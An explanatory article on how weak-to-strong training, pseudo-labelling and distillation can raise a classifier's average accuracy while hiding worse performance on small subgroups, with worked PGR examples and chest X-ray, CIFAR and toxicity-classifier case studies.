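# Hidden subgroup failures in strong models trained on weak labels

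## How an average can rise while a subset gets worse

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model to become more accurate than the source of the answers it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained large language models on the answers of much smaller ones. Researchers usually report the effect as an average over a whole test set. That average can rise while accuracy on part of the data falls. If that part contains the cases where a mistake does serious harm, the trained model may be both more accurate overall and more dangerous.

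### Training on weak labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays with or without a fracture, or replies that are harmful or harmless. It learns from examples that each have a label, which is a recorded answer. A weak label comes from a source that is often wrong, such as a small model, a rule that searches medical reports for keywords, or a person with too little time or expertise. This source is called the weak supervisor, and the model trained on its labels is called the student. The student is usually the more capable of the two. It has already learned from large amounts of text or images in a long first phase called pretraining, and the weak labels only direct what it has learned towards one task. For comparison, experimenters train another copy of the student on correct labels. They use the accuracy of this copy, called the ceiling model, to estimate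 how well the student could have done with good supervision.

A student model could simply learn to reproduce its supervisor's weak labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead outperform the supervisor, because a pretrained model may already represent the task well, in which case the labels need only indicate which task to perform. They also recognized that the student may learn the supervisor's errors where these follow a pattern that is easy to learn.

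People expect to need to train strong models on weak labels because of how developers train AI assistants now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of code too complicated for any human to reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the user's request. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the same case with a current example, since models already produce vast amounts of code. Research on how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors is called scalable oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols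 in production. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that when neither humans nor weaker models can fully verify an answer, their supervision may be systematically wrong as well as noisy.

Weak supervision can occur before machines are superhuman. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that a radiologist used to one kind of scanner may misread images from another, or mislabel diseases that are rare in their own practice. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, add the examples of medical labels that favour certain groups of patients and driving data that over-represent certain weather. Such errors cluster in particular kinds of cases, where an overall accuracy figure is least informative.

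### Slices and averages

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, whether or not anyone has named it. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for subsets that engineers pick out in advance because the application depends on them; one example is a self-driving car that fails to detect cyclists at night. This section uses the wider sense because the slice that gets worse may be one that nobody thought to pick out. *Domino* (2022), a paper on finding such subsets automatically, mentions that fracture detectors did worse on cervical fractures, which were rare in a set of pelvic X-rays. Researchers use the term "hidden stratification" for large differences between unlabelled subsets of one labelled class.

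Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. If slices divide a dataset without overlapping, then the accuracy on the whole is the sum of the slice accuracies, each multiplied by the slice's share of the data:

average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

Here p₁ is the share of the data in slice 1, a₁ is the accuracy on that slice, and the shares add up to 1. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) write the same sum with error rates instead of accuracies, and note that the sum can hide errors on subgroups whose share is close to zero.

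Take an invented example. Ordinary cases make up 95% of the data, and a safety-relevant slice makes up the other 5%.

| | Share of data | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 95% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Safety-relevant slice | 5% | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| All cases | 100% | 79.0% | 86.1% | 94.75% |

The supervisor's average is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79.0%. The student's is higher, at 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 50 = 86.1%, even though its accuracy on the slice is only 50%, ten points below the supervisor's. Over 10,000 cases, the student makes 760 fewer mistakes than the supervisor on ordinary cases and 50 more on the slice. Even a student that got every case in the slice wrong would average 83.6%, which is 4.6 points above the supervisor, so anyone looking only at the average would still see an improvement.

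Other summaries of the same numbers show the loss. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, falls from 60% to 50%. The unweighted mean of the two groups' accuracies falls from 70% to 69%. But to calculate either, an evaluator must already know which cases belong to the slice.

Tests of commercial language models show that average accuracy can rise while performance on some questions gets worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested successive OpenAI models on 900 benchmark questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, with reliable improvement on 17% of the problems and reliable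 decline on 6%. On an instruction-following test, the average rose by 1.9 points while 8.3% of the items got reliably worse. Xu and Wu compared finished products without regard to how OpenAI had trained them, so their results are not evidence about weak labels. The questions that got worse may also have nothing in common, whereas the members of a slice must share some feature.

### Performance gap recovered

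The standard score for weak-to-strong training is performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling model − weak supervisor)

A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. In the example, the student gained 7.1 points out of a possible 15.75, so its PGR is 0.45. Within each slice, the same formula gives 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53, on ordinary cases and −10 ÷ 30, or −0.33, on safety-relevant ones.

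Overall PGR is itself a weighted average of these slice scores, though the weights are not the slice sizes. The student's total gain is the sum of its gains on each slice, multiplied by slice size. Each of those gains equals the slice's PGR times the slice's gap, where the gap is the distance from supervisor to ceiling model. Dividing through by the total gap gives

overall PGR = Σ (size × gap × slice PGR) ÷ Σ (size × gap)

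Size times gap is 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 for ordinary cases and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 for the slice. The slice therefore gets 9.5% of the weight, almost twice its share of the data, because the supervisor was so poor there that the gap to recover was twice as large. It still has little effect on overall PGR. Ordinary cases contribute 0.905 × 0.53 = 0.48, and the slice subtracts 0.03. If the student had matched the supervisor's 60% on the slice, overall PGR would have been 0.48 instead of 0.45. A reader who saw only one of those figures could not tell whether the student had matched the supervisor on the slice or done worse.

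The identity holds for accuracy and any other measure that averages over single examples, but not for ROC AUC, which the research group EleutherAI used in its weak-to-strong experiments. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, so it also depends on comparisons between examples in different slices. PGR also means little when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is close to zero. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored almost perfectly on them. The same problem can arise in a slice where the ceiling model does hardly better than the supervisor, because a tiny change in accuracy then produces a huge positive or negative PGR.

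EleutherAI observes that a student which imitated its supervisor perfectly, flaws and all, would have a PGR of 0. The same must be true within a slice, so copying the supervisor's mistakes can't by itself make the slice's PGR negative. The student must also depart from the supervisor's answers and be wrong more often than right when it does. In the example, for every hundred slice cases, the student must get at least ten wrong that the supervisor got right, and more if it also corrects some of the supervisor's errors. The disagreement rate, the share of cases on which student and supervisor give different answers, is therefore at least 10% on that slice. This could happen if the student learned a rule that fits ordinary cases well and applied it to the slice, where the supervisor's less consistent judgement had been right more often.

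### What a slice is worse than

Whether a slice has got worse depends on the baseline, which varies between studies. Unless otherwise stated, a degraded slice here is one on which the student does worse than the weak supervisor. Jeon and colleagues make this comparison using PGR. They treated 19 kinds of image corruption, applied to a standard set of photographs, as separate domains, and on 11 of them the student did worse than the supervisor that had labelled its training images. Because each domain was scored separately, this result does not show an average hiding a loss. Liu and colleagues also compare their students with the weak supervisor.

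Another natural baseline is the same model before it trained on weak labels. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, study semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a small correctly labelled set and then on its own guesses about a much larger unlabelled one. Their benefit ratio resembles PGR but replaces the supervisor with the model as it was before the second stage, so the ratio is negative for a group that the second stage harmed. For a large language model, the equivalent baseline is its performance with a prompt alone, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues include in their experiments at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The choice of baseline can change whether training appears to have helped or harmed a group. Suppose the student in the example could have scored 70% on the slice from a prompt, and weak training took it to 65%. It would have beaten its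 supervisor by five points, but the training would have lowered its own score by five.

Some studies compare the student with the ceiling model. Students normally fall short of it, which shows only that bad labels hurt performance. Lukasik and colleagues use a similar baseline in their work on distillation, where a student learns from another model's predicted probabilities alongside the original labels. They compare this student with the same network trained on the original labels alone. The distilled students often do better on average, so the "ceiling" is a reference point and not a strict upper limit.

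Work on finding bad subsets often looks at only one model. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subset where a model's error exceeds its average error by some threshold. By that definition, the 5% slice was already an error slice for the supervisor, which scored 60% there and 79% overall. If a student raised accuracy on the slice to 70%, it would still be an error slice, even though the student did better there than the supervisor.

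A slice that gains less than the rest has not got worse either. If the student had reached 62% on the slice, the gap between the slice and ordinary cases would have grown from 20 points to 26, and slice PGR would have been 0.07. That may well be unfair to the people in the slice, but switching from supervisor to student would still improve their results. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed the same for some groups that started low and fell for others. Only the falls support a claim that training has made a subset worse.

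### Safety-relevant slices and evidence of masking

Whether a slice is safety-relevant depends on how much harm an error in it does, not on how often its cases occur. In the invented example, the student makes 760 fewer ordinary mistakes but 50 more on the slice, which is a net improvement only if a slice mistake does less than about 15 times the harm of an ordinary one. That is probably true if the slice mistake is a missed spelling error, but not if it is a missed pedestrian.

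*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) turns this into a scoring rule for tests of self-driving systems. A slice's weight rises with the severity of a missed hazard, how plausible the condition is in real use, how hard it is to detect, and the risk that good average results will lead people to rely on the system too much. In a trial on 1,000 street images, night scenes received a weight of 0.19 although there were only two of them, while motion blur, with a hundred images, received 0.05. The weights are engineering judgements, and they still partly depend on rarity, which Hüger gives as a reason for marking down glare and blur. In the same trial, a random sample of 200 images contained no night scenes, so no score calculated from it could have shown how the detector performed in the dark.

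To show that an average has masked a degraded slice, an experiment must compare the same student with the same baseline on the same test data, and find that the average rose while the slice's accuracy fell. Two separate training runs, one that helped on one dataset and one that hurt on another, would not be enough. The slice also needs enough cases. In a test set of 1,000, the 5% slice has 50 members, so a fall from 60% to 50% is a difference of five answers, which could be due to chance. A false alarm is more likely when someone has searched through many slices for the worst one.

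Finally, the test needs trusted labels, meaning labels reliable enough to count as the truth. If the weak labels were used instead, the supervisor would score 100% because it produced them, and every disagreement would count as a student error, even where the student had corrected the supervisor's mistake. EleutherAI similarly concludes that even if a superhuman model trained on unaided human judgement happens to generalize as intended, its human supervisors need a more reliable source of truth to confirm it.

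## Chest X-ray classifiers trained on labels mined from reports

The term "hidden stratification" comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). Its main example is an X-ray classifier that detected collapsed lungs well in patients who had already been treated, but much less well in untreated patients. The classifier learned from labels that a program extracted from radiology reports, so the case resembles weak-to-strong training, although the researchers did not set out to compare a student with its supervisor.

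### How a report becomes a label

In 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released a large collection of chest X-rays, which *ChestX-ray8* (2017) calls "machine-human annotated". An expanded version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and labels for 14 findings. A program made the labels by searching radiologists' reports from ordinary care for keywords for each finding. It also tried to recognize sentences that ruled a finding out.

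The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked the labels by eye in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). He used a lenient test, passing a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, but only 70% of the sampled images labelled as enlarged hearts passed, 60% of those labelled pneumonia, and 14% of those labelled emphysema. Emphysema is a disease of the lung tissue, but the program had also matched "subcutaneous emphysema", which means air under the skin. Negation causes errors too. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report from another collection that the labelling program recorded as pneumonia, although the report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

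A better program would not remove all of these errors, because reports are incomplete descriptions of images. Radiologists write for colleagues who know the patient, so they may leave out a known finding or write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray.

A correct label can also cover very different patients. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, and both cases receive the same label. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of the images labelled pneumothorax. Many of these images showed no other sign of a collapsed lung, so a model could learn little from them except what a drain looks like.

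### Three ways to look for hidden subsets

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three methods of finding such subsets, which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) described more fully in a longer paper of the same title. All three work on the test set, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

In schema completion, an expert lists the important subsets in advance and labels the test images with them. For a hip-fracture detector from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, a radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. For MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and shoulder X-rays marked only "normal" or "abnormal", the radiologist relabelled 714 images to separate fractures, metal hardware and degenerative joint disease. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal a subset the expert didn't list.

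Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives of a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled the test set for drains. Auditing requires less labelling, but it depends on the auditor noticing a pattern, which is difficult when a dangerous subset is small.

The table shows the results of these two methods. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model detects. An ROC AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

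| Task and measure | Whole class | A strong subset | A weak subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, ROC AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 (with drain) | 0.77 (without drain) |
| Abnormal limb X-ray, ROC AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal hardware) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | 98.1% | 100% (moderately displaced) | 90.0% (subtle) |

At a threshold where the pneumothorax classifier correctly cleared half of the negative images, it missed 1% of cases with a drain and 15% of those without. The 2019 paper reports differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, and the 2020 paper reports relative differences of over 20%. The 2020 wording fits the drain example, where 0.94 is 22% higher than 0.77, but it does not mean that accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

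The third method, algorithmic measurement, replaces the expert's search with clustering. The researchers used k-means to divide the test images in a class into two to five groups, based on the classifier's internal representation of each image. They then looked for two large groups with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, against 17% in the high-error group. The method failed on MURA, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Clustering needs little human labour until someone has to interpret the groups, but it works only if the model's representation separates the important subset from the rest. Later algorithms such as GEORGE and Domino build on the same idea.

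### Four causes, and what weak labels add

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons why a model does badly on a subset: the subset is rare, its visual features are subtle, its labels are poor, or it lacks a misleading cue that the model relies on elsewhere. They tested two of these reasons on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower classes. They trained a network on the broad classes alone, then measured its accuracy on each narrower class.

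The researchers first removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell from 69% to 65%, but accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. In a separate run, they kept all the dolphins but gave a quarter of them random wrong labels, which lowered dolphin accuracy to 73%. The drops were larger for mountains. Accuracy on them fell from 90% to 71% when three-quarters of the examples were missing, and almost as far, to 73%, when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

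Weak labels therefore worsen one of the four causes directly, especially when the errors are concentrated in one subset, as they are in MURA. Its original labels caught 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the degenerative joint disease, perhaps because radiologists considered some wear normal for the patient's age. The classifier performed worst on joint disease, even though it was the most common abnormality. Visibility also matters, since the classifier detected metal hardware best even though hardware was rarer than fractures and less accurately labelled.

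Weak labels can also strengthen a misleading cue. In Oakden-Rayner's audit, 90% of the pneumothorax labels were right overall, but only 60% of those on images without drains were. Many of the labels on images without drains were therefore on lungs that had not collapsed. In training, this would make the real signs of collapse less predictive of the label, while a drain would still predict it well. Perfect labels would not remove this cue, however, because a treated patient does count as having a pneumothorax.

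Rarity and subtlety are properties of the patients and the images, whatever the source of the labels. They influence where labels are wrong, since both people and programs make more mistakes on conditions that are hard to see. But hidden stratification can occur without bad labels. The hip-fracture data were of high quality, and the detector still missed about one in ten subtle fractures.

None of these results shows a student doing worse than its weak supervisor. The X-ray studies compare subsets within one classifier's results, and the CIFAR-100 experiments compare a network with one trained on the original data. The report-mining program is an awkward baseline because it can't classify an image that has no report. Its accuracy on patients without drains is also only partly known, because Oakden-Rayner checked the images it had labelled positive but not those where it might have missed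 a finding. The classifier could have been more or less accurate than its labels on these patients. The X-ray case does show that an overall score can hide a subset where failure is dangerous.

### Do classifiers rely on the drain?

Wrong test labels are another possible explanation for much of the gap between cases with and without drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe adding drain labels to the test set, but not correcting its pneumothorax labels. Suppose that 40% of the "pneumothoraces" without drains were mislabelled, as the audit suggests. A model that ranked the real ones as well as it ranked treated cases, and the mislabelled ones at chance, would score 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.76, close to the 0.77 they observed. The 40% is a rough estimate, since a sample of 50 positive images would contain only about ten without drains.

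Later work with better labels makes reliance on drains more plausible. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which an outline marks the collapsed area on each positive image. They tested large pretrained image models by training one simple layer on top of each. One of them, MedImageInsight, had an ROC AUC of 0.958 for pneumothorax overall. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, it detected 96.7% in the 457 images with a chest drain, but no model did better than guessing on the 138 images without one. After further training of the whole network, MedImageInsight reached 72.0% on the images without a drain.

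Models that learn from reports without mined labels show a similar pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match images with text. Five were better at recognizing pneumothorax when all the patients with the condition had drains than when none had them. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was worse than chance at this task on another dataset, so the absence of drains could not lower its performance much.

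The size of the gap varies with the test. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on top of one of the same six models and found an ROC AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also found errors in their drain labels. Human annotators had marked drains only on images with pneumothorax, so another model labelled the rest. That model had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

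Other recent studies have the same difficulty, because researchers still often measure the drain problem with weak labels, now predicted by a model. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) relies on predicted drain labels and warns that they may contain errors. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a drain detector for a different X-ray collection and kept only its most confident predictions. The detector achieved an ROC AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images from that collection.

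### Finding subsets when patient data are missing

Hospitals and manufacturers often lack the data for even a simple check by age or sex. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found that fewer than 19% of AI medical devices approved in the US report on age subgroups, and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity. To test whether clustering could help, Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier for enlarged hearts on CheXpertPlus, which has unusually rich patient data, and used a simplified version of Domino to divide 22,281 test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to about 0.9 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to about 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes.

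Some of that wider range arises because the algorithm clusters partly on the classifier's own predictions. In the worst group, the classifier called almost every image positive, so its accuracy there depended mainly on how often those calls were right. Other groups were easier to interpret, such as one made up largely of men with a high body mass index, in which the classifier found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. A few groups matched no recorded attribute. CheXpert's disease labels also come from reports, so a group might stand out because its labels are wrong.

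An earlier study by the same team, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a more extreme case in skin-lesion images. One group had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. The classifier got only 5% of the group right, so it must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPRA, a method that infers recognizable attributes instead of searching for unnamed clusters. For each attribute, such as age band or image quality, a separate model estimates from the image how likely each category is. CAPRA calibrates these estimates on a small set of images with recorded attributes, so that categories given a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. It then uses the calibrated probabilities to estimate the diagnostic model's error in each category. It gives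 most weight to attributes that it can infer reliably and whose categories differ widely in error. Developers can use the results to audit the diagnostic model, or to retrain it with more weight on the groups where it does badly.

The researchers added CAPRA to five existing training methods on each of three datasets, which consisted of retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, and balanced accuracy, which counts each diagnostic class equally, rose in 11. In the remaining combination, which used the strongest method for chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy fell from 89.5% to 81.0%.

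CAPRA can only examine attributes recorded for the calibration set. In the chest X-ray test these were sex, age, and two descriptions of the camera angle, so it could not have identified patients without drains as a group. Someone would first have had to suspect that drains mattered and label some examples.

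## Image and text classifiers trained on labels made by models

When the label source is a model, researchers can score it on the same test cases as its student, which they couldn't do with the report-mining program. Two studies from 2021 measured changes in both average and subgroup accuracy. Zhu and colleagues studied models that learn from their own predictions, and Lukasik and colleagues studied models that learn from another model's probabilities. Both found cases in which average accuracy rose while accuracy fell for some groups. However, the students were no more capable than the models that labelled their data, so the setting is similar to weak-to-strong training but doesn't test it directly.

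### Pseudo-labels and the error they carry over

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as the correct answer in training. In semi-supervised learning, pseudo-labels stand in for the true labels that most of the data lack. One popular method, MixMatch, makes several altered copies of each unlabelled image, averages the model's predictions on them, sharpens the average towards a single class, and trains the model to predict the result. Another method, UDA, penalizes the model when its prediction for an altered copy differs from its prediction for the original. The original prediction therefore serves as a label, although UDA creates no explicit one.

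Both methods help where the model starts out mostly right, because its predictions for the copies then converge on the right class. Where it starts out mostly wrong, the predictions converge on a wrong class, and training increases the model's confidence in that class.

Zhu and colleagues analysed a simplified version with two steps. A first model trains on the true labels and labels the remaining data once, and then a second model trains on everything. With probability 1 − δ, the second model's error rate obeys

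error ≤ (U ÷ N) × e + s + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of training examples, U is the number without true labels, and e is the first model's error rate. s measures how uncertain the pseudo-labels are, and is zero if each one is a single class. More unlabelled data shrinks the last term but not the first. Since nearly all the data are unlabelled, U ÷ N is close to 1, so a group's bound includes almost all of its initial error.

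The same mathematics gives a rule for when pseudo-labels should harm a group. If the group has L true labels, harm is likely when

(U ÷ N) × e > √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ L) − √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ N)

The right-hand side is the benefit of a larger sample. For a group with 100 true labels among 10,000 examples, and δ at 5%, pseudo-labels should do harm if the first model gets more than about 27% of the group wrong. With 400 true labels, the threshold falls to 12% because there is less sampling error to remove, although the first model should also make fewer mistakes with more labels.

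This rule compares two upper bounds, so it predicts only a tendency toward loss. The bound is also close to the true error only if the second model reproduces its pseudo-labels almost perfectly. A student that corrects many of those labels, as in weak-to-strong generalization, can do much better than the bound suggests.

To measure the effect in experiments, Zhu and colleagues defined the benefit ratio:

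benefit ratio = (semi-supervised model − first model) ÷ (fully supervised model − first model)

This ratio is PGR with the first model as the baseline. In the two-step version, the first model is also the weak supervisor, so a slice with a negative ratio is degraded by the default definition. MixMatch and UDA keep updating their pseudo-labels, so their supervisor changes during training.

### Which groups gained and which lost

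On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, MixMatch with 25 true labels per class improved classes that were already easy, such as cars, and left accuracy on dogs low. When half the classes, including dogs, had only 12 true labels each, accuracy on dogs ended lower than it started. In a harsher test, with 20 labels each for half the classes and 10 each for the other half, two classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four under UDA. Such losses were less common when true labels were more numerous and better balanced, and some classes that started below 30% accuracy improved.

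The CIFAR-100 test resembles the hidden-stratification experiment with dolphins and mountains, because Zhu and colleagues trained the model on 20 broad classes and scored it on the 100 narrower ones. Some narrow classes had negative benefit ratios even though all were the same size. When the researchers increased the number of true labels per narrow class from 5 to 40, average accuracy rose from 52.9% to 74.7%, and the standard deviation of the benefit ratios fell from 33 to 17 percentage points.

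They also used the Jigsaw collection of online comments, which has labels for toxicity and for the identities each comment mentions. The table gives benefit ratios as percentages of the gap to the fully supervised model, not percentage points of accuracy.

| Comments mentioning | 400 true labels, unbalanced | True-label set balanced | Both sets balanced | Both balanced, more true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
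| Asian people, toxic | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Black people, toxic | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Latinos, toxic | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| White people, toxic | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Asian people, non-toxic | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Black people, non-toxic | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Latinos, non-toxic | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| White people, non-toxic | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |

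In the unbalanced setting the mean ratio was 12.5%, but three of the eight groups did worse. For comments that mention Black people or Latinos, the model got better at identifying toxic comments and worse at identifying harmless ones. The reverse happened for comments that mention white people. Pseudo-labels may therefore have changed how readily the model calls comments about each group toxic more than they changed how well it tells toxic comments from harmless ones. A moderation system with this shift would remove more harmless posts about Latinos even if its average performance had improved.

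The losses may also be partly due to chance. The unbalanced collection has 511 non-toxic comments mentioning Latinos, and a tenth of them, about 51, went into the test set. If the fully supervised model was 20 points better than the first model on this group, a ratio of −13.8% would be a loss of 2.8 points, or one to two comments.

Balancing the groups reduced the number that lost accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues sampled the true-label set so that each group counted equally, two groups still lost accuracy. When they also balanced the pseudo-labelled set, only one did, but it was non-toxic comments mentioning white people, the group that had gained most in the unbalanced setting. Starting accuracy is evidently not the only factor that determines which groups lose. With more true labels, no group lost accuracy. The main text gives the number of true labels as 800, but the mean and spread match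 the appendix's results for 1,200. Balancing both sets is impractical because it requires labels for the unlabelled data.

Later work is mixed on whether the groups that start ahead gain most. *Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution* (2026) reports that the groups that started behind gained most when a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, had true labels for 5% of its data. Pseudo-labels raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 12.5% to 26.3% on adware, the hardest class, and from 36.5% to 44.3% on banking malware, the second hardest.

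Pseudo-labels can be much less accurate for some classes than for others. In *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), FixMatch produced pseudo-labels for a collection of scene photographs that were 49.2% accurate on average but only 5.3% accurate in the worst class. Balancing the pseudo-labels does not always help. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) tested a classifier that predicted gender from faces and drew its pseudo-labels in fixed proportions. Accuracy and fairness both improved on racially balanced data, but when the data shared the first model's biases, the classifier fell even further behind on East Asian women.

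### Distillation and the hardest classes

In distillation, the teacher's probabilities carry more information than bare labels. A rating of 70% dog, 25% wolf and 5% cat, for example, also shows which wrong answer is the most plausible. Developers mostly use distillation to turn large models into small ones. The standard training objective mixes two sources of supervision:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on the true label + α × loss on the teacher's probabilities

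Lukasik and colleagues set α to 0.2 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their CIFAR students learned from the teacher's outputs alone. The teacher and student often had the same network design, which is called self-distillation. The table compares distilled students with the same networks trained only on true labels. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

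| Data | Teacher → student | Change in average accuracy | Change on hardest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 (worst ten) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 → ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 (worst ten) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 → ResNet-56 | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst one) |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | ResNet-56 → ResNet-56 | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst one) |
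| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | ResNet-56 → ResNet-56 | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst ten) |

The researchers ranked the classes separately for each model, so the ResNet-34 student's worst ten may not be the baseline's worst ten. The drop still implies that the student scored at least 2.6 points below the baseline on the same ten classes, the student's worst ten, because the baseline must have scored at least as well on those as on its own worst ten. Lukasik and colleagues tried six pairs of networks on ImageNet. The worst-ten score fell in all six, and the average rose in four.

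In the long-tailed CIFAR datasets, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. This imbalance alone did not predict whether distillation would do harm. Distillation improved accuracy on the single worst class for both ordinary CIFAR-100 and long-tailed CIFAR-10. On long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst classes. The drop on ImageNet was about 0.3 points across the hundred worst classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst ten classes fell from 2.33% to 0.87%, a small loss in practice because the baseline was already nearly useless on them. In a separate set of runs, accuracy on the worst ten classes was 3.0% without distillation, 0.9% after one round, and zero after a second round in which the student became the next teacher. Average accuracy stayed above its starting point throughout.

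Comparing a self-distilled student with the baseline is closer to a weak-to-strong comparison than it first appears, because the teacher and the baseline are networks of the same design trained on the same true labels. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, a student trained only on its teacher's outputs therefore did better on average than a network much like its teacher, but worse on the hardest classes. The baseline is less like the teacher on ImageNet, because Lukasik and colleagues stopped the teacher's training early.

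They also measured accuracy for groups of people in the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. The teacher was a set of 500 decision trees and the student was a single tree. Distillation raised the student's balanced accuracy, which counts high and low earners equally, from 76.2% to 79.3%. The paper's summary says accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women, but the detailed results show that each figure covers only part of the group. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for low-earning Asian and Pacific Islander men and rose by 19.6 points for high-earning ones, so accuracy for the whole group rose if more than 23% of these men were high earners. The 2.4-point fall was for high-earning Black women, and accuracy for low-earning Black women hardly changed.

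As with the toxic comments, part of the explanation is a change in how often the model gives one answer. The distilled tree predicted high incomes more often, which raised accuracy on high earners by 7.4 points and lowered it on low earners by 1.2. Only 24% of the people were high earners, so ordinary accuracy rose by about 0.9 points, while balanced accuracy rose by 3.1.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, followed up this work with significance tests. Distilling a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 changed the relative accuracy of up to 408 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, raising it for some and lowering it for others. Their test would flag about 50 classes by chance.

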